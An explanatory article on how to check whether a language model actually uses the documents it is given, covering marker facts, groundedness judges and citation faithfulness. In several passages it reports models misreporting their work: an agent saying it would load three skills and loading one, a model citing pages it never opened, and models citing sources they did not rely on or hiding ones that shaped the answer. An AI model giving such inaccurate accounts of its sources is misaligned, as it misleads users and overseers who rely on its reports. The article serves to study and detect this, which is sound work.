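# Whether a language model uses the documents it is given: why supplying them is not enough, and how to check

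## What it means for a model to use a document

A large language model is a program that, after training on a large body of text, writes text one word or piece of a word at a time. People often give a model a document to answer questions from, such as a product manual, a company's refund policy, a page of search results, or a notice about recent events. The model often bases its answer on that material, as people assume it will, but it may also never open the document, read it and answer from what it learned in training, or cite it for a statement that came from somewhere else. The answer can look much the same in every case. Researchers study the problem under names such as context utilisation, evidence utilisation and faithfulness.

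### Memory and context

Parametric knowledge, also called the model's memory, is what a model can state from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, without being given a document. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, Anthropic's tutorial on its Claude models, describes this knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists three well-known gaps: models confidently state falsehoods when a question goes beyond what they reliably know, their knowledge becomes outdated, and they know little about private material such as a company's own code.

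Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date at which its knowledge stops. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. Anthropic distinguishes the date when the training data ends from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most complete and dependable. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for both dates, and the model came out on 1 September. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four models in the current range. The gap between a model's cutoff and the present grows for as long as people keep using the model. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic's line-up still included Claude Haiku 4.5, whose knowledge stopped in February 2025.

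The context is all the text a model can read while it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows* guide compares it to working memory, as opposed to the body of text the model learned from. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, attached documents, whatever the model's tools return, and the model's own output as it writes. Current Claude models take up to a million tokens (the word pieces in which models read), or roughly 555,000 words by Anthropic's conversion, which is enough for most manuals.

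A supplied document can reach the model in three ways. The simplest is to paste it into the model's input. For example, Anthropic put a notice in the standing instructions of Claude Opus 5 that it had suspended access to two other Claude models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). These events happened after the model's training data ended, so without a search tool the model could get the dates only from the notice. That makes the dates marker facts, which are facts whose appearance in an answer shows that the document affected it.

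Alternatively, software can pick the document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection and puts the passages it finds into the context before the model answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q*, given a collection *D*, as a sum over the documents *d* in it:

P(a | q, D) = Σ P(a | q, d) × P(d | q, D)

The first factor is the chance that the model gives answer *a* with document *d* in front of it, and the second is the chance that the search picks *d*. The formula still holds if the document makes no difference. If the model would answer the same way whatever it read, P(a | q, d) equals P(a | q) for every document. Since the search probabilities add up to one, the sum then reduces to P(a | q), the chance that the model gives that answer from memory, even if the search found the right page.

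The last way is to leave the document where the model can open it. This is common with agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools to search, read files and run commands. Some agents have skills, which are packaged sets of instructions. The agent sees only a skill's name and description until it loads the rest. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill as "not self-executing" because the agent has to decide whether it applies, which parts to follow and when to stop using it. Coding agents have left the documentation for Next.js, a framework for building websites, unopened. A context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md avoids this problem because the agent's software pastes it in automatically.

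### The stages between supply and use

A document can be available to a model, or even in its context, without affecting the answer. Several things have to happen before the document shapes the answer and the reader learns that it did, and each can go wrong separately.

1. The document is available. This fails when the search cannot reach it: *MemAudit* (2026) found that evidence often sat in an agent's long-term memory store while the store's normal retrieval did not bring it back.
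2. The model opens it. This fails when the model skips the step, sometimes after planning it. In one run in *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), an agent announced that it would load three skills and loaded one.
3. The model attends to it, meaning that the relevant passage has some effect on the computation. This fails more often in long contexts, where accuracy and recall decline, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot.
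4. The model accepts it over memory where the two disagree. This fails when the answer repeats the old fact although the new one is in plain view.
5. The model applies it in the answer. This fails when the evidence is in hand and the conclusion is still wrong, as happened in a third of the failed runs in one part of *ACED-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents gather and act on causal evidence.
6. The model reports it truthfully as a source. This fails in both directions, through silence about a text that changed the answer and through credit to one that did not. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, found most of eleven leading models rarely disclosing the influence, and the rest also crediting text that had made no difference.

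How a document reaches the model matters, because a pasted document cannot fail at the second stage. The boundaries between stages are also not sharp. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) divides the middle of the sequence more finely: a model can miss the evidence, pick up only part of it, pick up a distractor instead, combine several passages badly, or find the right material but give the wrong form of answer. Separating the stages is useful because they call for different repairs. In *MemTrace* (2026), a test of long-term memory systems, most errors were not caused by the search being unable to reach the evidence, so a better search engine would not have fixed most of them.

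A model should not always accept a document over its memory, because the document may be wrong and the memory right. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, distinguish documents that support what the model knows, complement it, conflict with it, or are irrelevant to it. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and o1, are now several generations old. Those models tended to set their own knowledge aside whenever any text was present, even when the question needed both. A model can therefore rely too much on a document as well as too little, and fixing one problem may well worsen the other.

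It is also unclear how often the fourth stage matters outside the laboratory. Knowledge conflicts, where the document and the model's memory give different answers to the same question, are easy to create artificially, and many experiments consist entirely of them. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that they are rare in documents retrieved for real claims, and that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject what they are given. But conflict is normal when someone supplies a document because the model's memory is out of date, as with a list of this month's prices.

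### Use as dependence

A model uses a document if its answer would have been different, in the relevant respect, had the document been absent or had different contents. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence. Because it concerns behaviour, one can test it without knowing what happens inside the network. Xia states explicitly that such a test does not identify the hidden computation behind any single answer.

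The definition needs both halves because removing a document doesn't always reveal that a model's answer can depend on it. For example, a model might be given a page stating that Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* and asked who directed the film. If the model learned this in training, it will still answer Nolan when the page is removed. But if the page is changed to name another director, the model may give that name instead. If it does, the page could influence its answer all along, and removal didn't show this because the page agreed with what the model had already learned.

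The words "in the relevant respect" exclude cases where a document changes the answer but has no bearing on the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes asking a model about the same film after giving it an unrelated passage on medieval poetry. In experiments of this type by Cheng and colleagues, six models abandoned their learned answer in more than 60 percent of cases. Nothing in the passage bore on who directed the film, so it would be odd to count this as using it, even though it changed the answer. The phrase also allows for long answers, in which one figure may depend on the document and the rest on memory.

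Because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, a single comparison proves little. Zhou and colleagues compare one answer given with the text to four given without it, holding everything else fixed. They count the text as influential if the first answer matches what the text points to and at most one of the other four does. They count it as not influential if three or four of the others match, or if the first answer did not follow the text. If the first answer follows the text and exactly two of the others match, they leave the case unscored. This is narrower than the full definition because it tests only the effect of removing the text. A page that confirms what the model would have answered without it counts as not influential, and so does a mistaken hint that prompts the model to correct it. The narrower definition is arguably the right one for readers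 who want to know whether the answer independently supports the page.

Three common inferences fail under this definition, as one case shows. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked a model with web search, in a prompt dated 8 August 2026, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of the pages, and answered that he was, citing paypal.com. Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March.

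Supplying a document, citing it, or answering correctly does not show that the model used it. In this exchange, the model could have opened the pages but opened none. It cited an article on the company's own site without opening it, and because the article was itself out of date, a reader who followed the link could have been reassured that the answer was right. Had the same exchange taken place in January, when Chriss still held the post, the same reply, after one search and with no page opened, would have been correct. Most facts have not changed recently, so this is the usual situation. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) found that on existing tests of retrieval, three models answered between 31 and 78 percent of the questions correctly with no document.

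The PayPal log shows that the model read no page in full, but the reply could have come from memory or from a stale preview line in the search results. The only way to tell is to rerun the model with those results changed. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the document, because the model may have read the right passage and failed at the fifth stage.

### Disposition

Whether a model opens a manual that nobody told it to open depends partly on its dispositions, the tendencies it has from training. The term comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the usual analysis, which pairs a stimulus condition with a characteristic manifestation. A glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. For a model, the stimulus might be a question about something that could have changed since training, and the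 manifestation a search. To call the model disposed to search is to predict what it would do, without assuming that it has inner experience, curiosity or caution.

A glass wrapped in packing material will not break when struck, but many philosophers hold that it is still fragile and that the packing only masks this disposition. Similarly, a model that tends to look things up will not do so if the developer has given it no search tool. Anthropic's tutorial mentions a subtler influence, the effort setting. At higher effort, Claude is more likely to look things up before answering. Whether low effort masks the disposition or alters it is debatable (philosophers disagree about the glass too), but anyone who reports how often a model consults a document should also report the effort setting.

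The other complication is mimicry, in which something external makes an object behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it will end up in pieces if someone who hates the sound of styrofoam tears it apart whenever it is struck. Similarly, when software loads a context file into every session, the answers reflect the file even though the model may have no tendency to look for one. Disposition also differs from ability, since a model that reads a page well when given it may seldom open one unprompted.

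### What each check requires

The checks differ most in what the person checking needs. Anyone with the answer and the document can look for a missing marker fact or a statement that the document contradicts. Judging a citation also requires the cited page. Finding out whether the model opened a document requires the trace, which is the log of files opened, searches made and commands run. The developer of an agent normally has this log, but the user of a chat product may see only part of it.

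To see how removing a document changes the answer, an evaluator must be able to run the question several times with and without it, keeping the model and the rest of the context the same. To tell whether the model ignored the document or didn't need it, the evaluator must also run the question with oracle evidence, which means giving the model only the exact passages that the answer requires. Altering the document, for instance so that it contradicts what the model learned in training, requires control over the text that the model receives, including the search results if the document comes from a search.

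Looking for the cause inside the network requires the weights, or at least access to the intermediate computations, and outsiders have that only for models whose developers publish the weights. Walters and colleagues could follow the searches of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but they used three open-weight models for the internal analysis. One remedy, changing how a document is supplied, requires control of the prompt or the software around the model. Another, training the model to consult documents, requires the weights or a developer's fine-tuning service.

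## Reading the answer for signs that the document was not consulted

The easiest check needs only the document and the answer, so the user of a chat product can do it as easily as the developer. The checker lists the document's marker facts before reading any answer, then records, wherever one was relevant, whether the answer gives the document's value, an older value or nothing at all. The checker considers weaker signs, such as vague wording and outdated names, last. This method is fairly good at showing that a fact in the answer came from the document. It is worse at showing that the model never consulted the document, because a model can process a page and still repeat what it learned in training.

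### Choosing marker facts

The most useful marker facts are those that changed after the model's training data ended. The document then contains one value and the model learned another in training, so a checker who knows both can tell which one appears in the answer.

One example is the record for factoring RSA challenge numbers. RSA is a common encryption method that relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors, and the challenge numbers exist to measure that difficulty. In early 2020 a French and American team factored one of 829 bits (binary digits), according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), a news release from the University of California San Diego. Eric Lu broke that record on 3 September 2026 by factoring an 862-bit number, which *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported the same day. On 19 September the Anthropic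 researcher Stephen Weis used Claude to factor the 896-bit number, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two factors. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors the security of RSA keys, still listed 896 bits as the public record on 1 December. The document value is therefore 896 bits, and the old value is 829.

The other example is the best score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects. Human evaluators decide whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported 2.5 percent for the best agent in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

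Both new values appeared after the knowledge cutoffs of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so neither model can have learned them in training.

The RSA record is the better marker because everything written about it for six and a half years gave the same number, so a model answering from memory will probably give 829. The leading score on the Remote Labor Index changed much faster. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 4.17 percent for a later leader, then 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. A model might remember any of these, and a checker who had listed only 2.5 percent as the old value would not know how to interpret an answer of 15.8.

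A checker can also misjudge an answer that expresses a value in a different form. As Cook notes, the number in an RSA challenge's name sometimes counts decimal digits and sometimes bits. RSA-250 is the 829-bit number from 2020, so an answer that calls RSA-250 the record has given the old value, even if it never mentions "829". RSA-896 has 270 decimal digits, so "a 270-digit number" should count as the document value if the document gives the size in bits. (RSA-270 is a different challenge number, with 895 bits, that was also factored in 2026.) The checker should write down such equivalents in advance. The question must not name RSA-896, because the name contains the answer.

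Exact figures are better than trends or yes-or-no facts for checking whether a model used a document, because they are harder to guess. A model that has seen the Remote Labor Index rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent could guess that it has risen further, perhaps even to "over a third", but is very unlikely to guess the exact figure, 41.3 percent. By contrast, it has a good chance of guessing correctly whether anyone has broken the 2020 factoring record.

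Marker facts also stop working once a model has trained on them. After a model has trained on text from late 2026, "896 bits" in its answer is no longer evidence that it used the document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, faced this problem when they designed a test of web search. They observed that a question is certain to require a search only if its answer is missing from the model's training data and present in the search results. They didn't build the test that way, because training data and cutoff dates differ between models. Checking a single model with a known cutoff is easier, but requires a new list of marker facts when the model changes.

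If the model can search the web, the new value might have come from another page, so the marker shows only that the answer contains current information, not that this document supplied it. A detail found only in the document, such as a clause number in an unpublished contract, avoids this problem.

The checker has to write the list before reading the answers. Someone who has just read a fluent answer tends to notice the facts it contains and decide that the missing ones weren't important. ZeroEntropy's *Right Doc, Wrong Answer* (2026), a troubleshooting guide from a vendor of search software, has a similar rule for wrong answers, which is to read the retrieved passages and answer the question yourself without looking at the model's output.

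### Marking each opportunity

An opportunity is a place in an answer where a marker fact was relevant, whether or not the answer mentions it. The checker marks each opportunity *document value* if the answer gives the value in the document, *old value* if it gives a value that used to be current, and *silent* if it gives neither.

Suppose a user supplies a one-page briefing that contains the two current values but not the old ones, and asks for a short paragraph on how good AI is at code-breaking and freelance work. The four answers below are invented examples.

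| Invented answer | RSA record | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| "The largest RSA challenge number factored so far has 896 bits. The best agent completes 41.3 percent of test projects to a professional standard." | Document value | Document value |
| "The factoring record is RSA-250, set in 2020. AI agents can complete only about 2.5 percent of freelance projects." | Old value | Old value |
| "AI has contributed to recent progress in factoring, and agents can handle a growing share of freelance work." | Silent | Silent |
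| "The factoring record rose from 829 to 896 bits in September 2026. The best agents complete 15.8 percent of freelance projects." | Document value | Old value |

The mark depends on which value the answer presents as current. The last answer mentions 829 bits as history, so it is still marked "document value". Its other figure, 15.8 percent, was the best published result for a while, so it counts as an old value even though it isn't the original 2.5.

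That answer also shows why the marks should be applied to individual facts rather than to whole answers. Unless the model searched elsewhere, the 896 must have come from the briefing, so the model consulted at least part of it. The 15.8 percent suggests that the model missed a line, or read it but answered from memory. The 2.5 percent in the second answer is much better evidence that the model skipped the briefing, because nothing else in that answer came from it either.

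The old value must also be absent from the document, or at least clearly dated there. The Center for AI Safety page shows 2.5 and 15.8 percent side by side, so if that page were the supplied document, an answer of 2.5 percent could be a misreading of it. Similarly, ZeroEntropy describes a case in which a search retrieves both a 2019 policy and its 2024 replacement, and the model answers from the older one. That answer is out of date even though the model read what it was given.

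### What a tally supports

Imagine that a checker has marked 100 opportunities and found 62 document values, 23 old values and 15 silences. (These numbers are invented too.)

The 62 document values are the strongest evidence in the result. If the facts are good markers and the model had no other source for them, the document made a difference in those 62 places. But they don't show that the model used the document well, because an answer can quote 896 bits correctly and still draw a foolish conclusion from it.

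The 23 old values show that the document did not determine the answer on those points. They don't show which stage failed, from opening the document to accepting it over memory. *The Knowledge Contamination Problem*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, treats a confident, outdated answer as the characteristic sign of memory overriding a page that the search had correctly found. That reading fits when the log confirms that the page was in the context. If only the answer is available, it is just as plausible that the model never opened the page.

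An old value may even be what the user asked for. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, compared instructions to answer only from the retrieved text, to prefer that text but fall back on memory, and to answer from memory unless unsure. Under the last of these, a model that confidently gives the old value is following its instructions. The checker therefore needs to know what the model was instructed to do before counting 23 old values as failures.

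The 15 silences support no conclusion by themselves. Leaving them out gives 62 out of 85, or 73 percent, but assumes that the silent cases would have divided like the others. It is safer to say that the document made a difference in 62 to 77 percent of opportunities, depending on how many of the silences it influenced.

The total of 100 can also make the result look more precise than it is. The usual 95 percent interval around 62 percent, about 52 to 71, assumes that the opportunities are independent, but they come in groups. Suppose the 100 came from 20 answers with five marker facts each. The 23 old values might be spread thinly over most of the answers, which would suggest that the model reads the document but misses things. Or they might all come from five answers, which would suggest that the model didn't open the document in a quarter of cases. These problems need different fixes but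 produce the same totals, so the checker should also report the marks by answer.

### Why silence is ambiguous

An answer may omit a marker fact because the fact never reached the model, but also because the user wanted only two sentences, the model prioritized other material, or the checker wrongly thought the fact was relevant.

The document may also be the reason an answer leaves something out. Suppose that without the briefing, the model would have written that the factoring record is 829 bits. With the briefing, which conflicts with that figure, it omits the record. The model used the briefing under the definition of use as dependence, because its answer would have been different without it. But the answer looks the same as one from a model that did not use the briefing, and only rerunning the question without the document can distinguish the two cases.

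Asking more directly removes most silences. "What is the current RSA factoring record?" nearly forces the model to give a number. But it also indicates which line of the briefing is relevant, so the test measures whether the model can find a fact on request. Someone who wants to know whether the model consults the briefing unprompted has to ask the broader question and accept some silences. Asking both kinds of question and tallying the results separately probably makes sense.

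### Weaker signs

When an answer has no marker facts to check, or too few, other features of the text can suggest that the model did not consult the document, though each can also appear when it did.

*Generic advice where the document is specific.* In made-up examples from ZeroEntropy's guide, a document sets a limit of 60 requests per minute and the answer describes the limits as "generous", or a document specifies AES-256-GCM encryption and the answer mentions "industry-standard encryption". Someone who had never seen the document could have given either answer. But the guide attributes most such answers to prompts that ask the model to be helpful and concise, which encourage it to summarise several documents instead of committing to one. A model following such a prompt may have read every document. The guide therefore claims too much when it treats low word overlap between answers and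 documents as confirmation that the model answers largely from its training.

*Outdated names or interfaces.* If the manual gives a menu's new name but the answer uses the old one, this suggests, as an outdated value would, that the model did not consult the manual. The evidence is weaker if the user's question contained the old name, since the model may be repeating the user's wording, or if the software still accepts both names.

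*Remarks about a training cutoff.* An opening warning that the information may be out of date suggests that the model is relying on memory. But models also add such warnings routinely, sometimes next to a figure taken directly from the document. A missing warning doesn't show that the model used the document, because the outdated answers that tianpan.co describes contain no hedging.

*Detail found in neither source.* An answer sometimes contains a precise figure, such as a factoring record of 912 bits, that is in neither the document nor any earlier record. The model probably made it up, which is easier to explain if the document was not in its context. But a model can also garble a number it has read or calculate a new one from several, so the checker should try the obvious calculations before calling a figure invented.

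An answer may thank the user for a "comprehensive briefing" and then give advice that the briefing contradicts. A model can write such praise from a file name or title alone, so the praise shouldn't count as evidence that it used the document. The contradiction is a sign that it didn't, and the checker can mark it like any other outdated value.

### Weighing a sign

The likelihood ratio gives a way to compare these signs. It divides how often a sign appears in answers from a model that did not consult the document by how often it appears in answers from a model that did:

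likelihood ratio = P(sign | not consulted) / P(sign | consulted)

After seeing the sign, the checker updates their belief by multiplying their earlier odds by this ratio. Odds of *r* to 1 correspond to a probability of *r* / (*r* + 1).

Suppose, with invented rates, that an old value appears in 70 percent of answers written without consulting the document and in 5 percent of those written after consulting it. The ratio is 14 to 1, so starting from even odds, finding the old value raises the probability that the model did not consult the document to about 93 percent. Suppose also that generic phrasing appears in 60 percent of answers written without consulting the document and in 40 percent of the others. The ratio is then only 1.5 to 1, and finding generic phrasing raises the probability from 50 to 60 percent. Generic phrasing is poor evidence because it is common even when the model consults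 the document, although it is nearly as common as the old value when the model does not.

The starting odds matter as much as the sign. If the model normally skips the document only one time in ten, the odds start at 1 to 9:

| Sign (invented rates) | Ratio | Probability of "not consulted", starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old value | 14 | 93% | 61% |
| Generic phrasing | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |

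For a model that nearly always reads its documents, then, even an old value leaves considerable doubt, and generic phrasing barely registers.

The ratio of 14 depends heavily on the 5 percent, the share of consulted answers in which the model read the new value and gave the old one anyway. If that share were 35 percent, the ratio would fall to 2, and the probability, starting from even odds, would fall to 67 percent. It isn't safe to assume that the rate is low, because Wu and colleagues found that it can depend on the model and the instructions in ways that are hard to predict. When the retrieved text contradicted memory, switching to the instruction to use only that text lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models by up to 10.2 percent and raised that of Qwen 2.5 models by nearly 20 percent. Here accuracy means giving the answer that the instruction called for. Both families are old by now,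 but the difference between them is a reason to measure the rates on the model being checked. The checker can do this with a batch of answers for which logs show whether the model opened the document.

When several signs appear together, their ratios can be multiplied only if the signs are independent once we know whether the model consulted the document, and they usually aren't. Five old values in one answer, each with a ratio of 14, would give odds of more than 500,000 to 1. But a model that had read every word would also produce all five if it tended to favor its memory over the document, so each old value after the first adds much less evidence than the multiplication suggests.

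### Automatic groundedness judges

Reading answers by hand is slow, so developers often give the job to a second language model. This model, called a groundedness judge, receives the document, the question and the answer, and checks whether the document supports the answer's claims. The best-known public test of this kind is Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024). Google DeepMind (2025) announced a broader suite of tests in December, which includes a second version of *FACTS Grounding* with new judges.

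In the second version, described by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, human raters wrote requests that call for long answers about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Each request comes with an instruction to use only the document. Two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, judge every answer, because models tend to favour their own output. An answer passes only if it properly addresses the request and the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores, and the highest published was 74.2 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

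The judges compare the answer with the document, but this comparison does not show where a claim came from. For example, one document in the test compares free-market, command and mixed economies. A model could list the usual advantages of each from memory, and a judge would find support for all of them in the document.

Some answers pass a groundedness test without drawing on either source. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This counts as fully grounded, although a model could have written it from the question alone. Their test rejects such answers for failing to address the request, because otherwise a model could raise its score by being vague. A developer's groundedness judge will reward vague answers too if it lacks a similar rule.

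A failing result is also ambiguous. If a model takes nine facts from the document and adds a tenth, true one from memory, the whole answer fails. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating retrieval systems, instead splits an answer into claims and checks each against the retrieved passages. This assesses a long answer more fairly, but it still measures whether the passages support the claims, not whether the model got the claims from them.

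The judges also often disagree with people about whether a document supports an answer. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 320 answers, of which people had rated 252 as grounded and 68 as not. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they published. The first three rows show the judges from the first version of the test, with their original instructions, and the last two rows show the judges from the second. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for a judge's "not grounded" verdict as a sign of an ungrounded answer.

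| Judge | Ungrounded answers passed (of 68) | Grounded answers failed (of 252) | Likelihood ratio of a "not grounded" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 29 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 54 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 42 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 69 | 2.5 |

The newer judges catch many more ungrounded answers, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still passes about half of them and GPT-5 about a third. They also raise more false alarms. Human raters agreed with fewer than half of the "not grounded" verdicts from either model. Gemini 1.5 Pro's "not grounded" verdicts were the most trustworthy of the five judges', but it gave only 13 in 320 answers, so its ratio of 12 is uncertain and it is nearly useless for finding problems.

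Plain accuracy is misleading here. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 76 percent of the answers and GPT-5 on 72 percent, but a judge that passed every answer would have agreed on 79 percent. For this reason, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues chose their judges by macro-F1, which averages separate scores for grounded and ungrounded answers. Both judges scored about 65 out of 100, while one that passed every answer would have scored about 44.

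These figures come from late 2025, and stronger models may make better judges. But a judge that matches human ratings on one generation of models can still fail on the next. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3 percent. On newer models, the judge's pass rate was much higher than the human rate: 17.9 percent against 6.25 for GPT-5.5, and 18.8 against 8.33 for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Judging freelance work requires opening design files and operating professional software, so a judge that only reads text may stay more accurate. Even so, it would be unwise to trust an absolute groundedness rate without checking a fresh sample by hand after every change of model.

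The judge's task is much easier if the checker supplies the list of marker facts and asks only which value each answer presents as current. Choosing between 896 bits, 829 bits and neither takes far less judgement than deciding whether a document supports every claim in a long answer, and a person can verify a sample in minutes. The result is also better evidence of whether the model used the document, because the model could not have supplied the document's value from memory.

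## Checking citations and the model's own account of its sources

A citation makes checking easier because it points to one passage in the context. For the citation to show that the model used that passage, the source must exist, support the sentence, and have influenced what the model wrote. A reader can check the first two by opening the source. Influence is harder to check, because the model could write the same answer with the same citations without drawing on the passage.

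*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was also in the context and had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model might write that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a page that says so. If the model took the answer from the page, the citation is faithful. If it produced the answer from its training and then cited the page because it matched, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The paper's term for this is post-rationalisation.

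Someone who supplies a document usually wants the answers to change when the document does, and a correct citation doesn't guarantee that they will. This makes no difference to a reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital, as long as the page and the model's memory agree, because the page confirms the answer whether or not the model used it.

### Whether the source exists and supports the sentence

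Language models used to invent references often. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) found that models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40 to 70 percent of the time. GPT-4 with a search engine didn't invent addresses, but nearly half of its responses contained statements that its references didn't support.

The published version of that work, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), has newer models and more data. Wu, Wu and colleagues used their evaluation tool, SourceCheckup, to test seven models on 800 medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses had at least one such statement. These figures suggest that unsupported statements are concentrated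 in some responses. If every response had five statements, each with an independent 30 percent chance of lacking support, only 17 percent of responses would be fully supported, but more than half were.

Research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a cited report, have a similar problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models on research questions and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For GPT-5.4, almost every link worked and 94 percent of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 48 percent of the claims. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 77 percent. As the limit on tool calls (searches and page visits) rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for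 Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of these failures may come from the scoring. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the software treats it as the source for every uncited sentence before it, though the link may have been intended for only some of them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes much higher figures from a different test, ranging from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. The ranking of models within one test is probably more reliable than any of the percentages.

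A system can also use a source without citing it. Research systems often divide the work among several agents, so the agent that writes the report may never see the original pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent's output with its own input in three such systems. An agent might write something its input didn't support, rely on a note that had no citation, drop a citation, or keep only some of the citations it needed. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85 percent of the errors in final reports began with the agent that assembles the report. About 31 percent of that agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. Agents that summarised one document at a time had much lower error rates, between 1 and 15 percent.

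A bad or missing citation is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored its documents.

### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for pages to cite that agree with it, so the citations can't reflect how the model reached the answer. A model that writes citations along with the text can also make a claim without relying on a source and then cite one that agrees, which is harder to notice. This can happen because the model predicts the next word of the answer and whether to cite separately.

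van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found signs of this inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They gave it a one-sentence document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, asked for the capital, and traced what led the model to add a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name, here Uganda, appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. It could therefore cite a document for being about Uganda, wherever "Kampala" came from.

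Wallat and colleagues had already tested for the same weakness by altering the passages given to a model. They reasoned that if a model cites the passage it used, adding a few stray words to another passage shouldn't change the citation. They tested Command R+, which its developer, Cohere, had trained to give cited answers. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short cited phrase from the model's answer, usually two to four tokens long, appended it to a different passage, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, they checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

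It did so in 12 percent of cases when the altered passage was chosen at random, 57 percent when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the context.

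Their rates were lower. When the words were planted in relevant but uncited passages, the citation followed them for 14 percent of claims from Natural Questions, 9 and 15 percent on two other sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 3 percent on a set drawn from the wider web. The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. Such a passage still appears among the citations 79 to 90 percent of the time after planting, but it appears 100 percent of the time with nothing planted, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words drew the citation.

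The gap between 57 and 14 percent on the same question set is large, but the experiments used different models, chose the planted words differently, and counted different answers, so neither figure is a general rate. Khan and Bhuyan also point out a more charitable reading, that once the words are in the cartoon passage, a model might cite it because it was instructed to answer from the passages.

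Even if we interpret the result less favorably to the model, the test shows only that the model cites documents with matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may well have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong one.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where a model's answers came from. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, changed it throughout the passages, and asked again. If the model gave the new value, it was using the passages, and if it repeated the original, it was using its memory. For example, the altered passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model answered 1977 and cited three of those passages.

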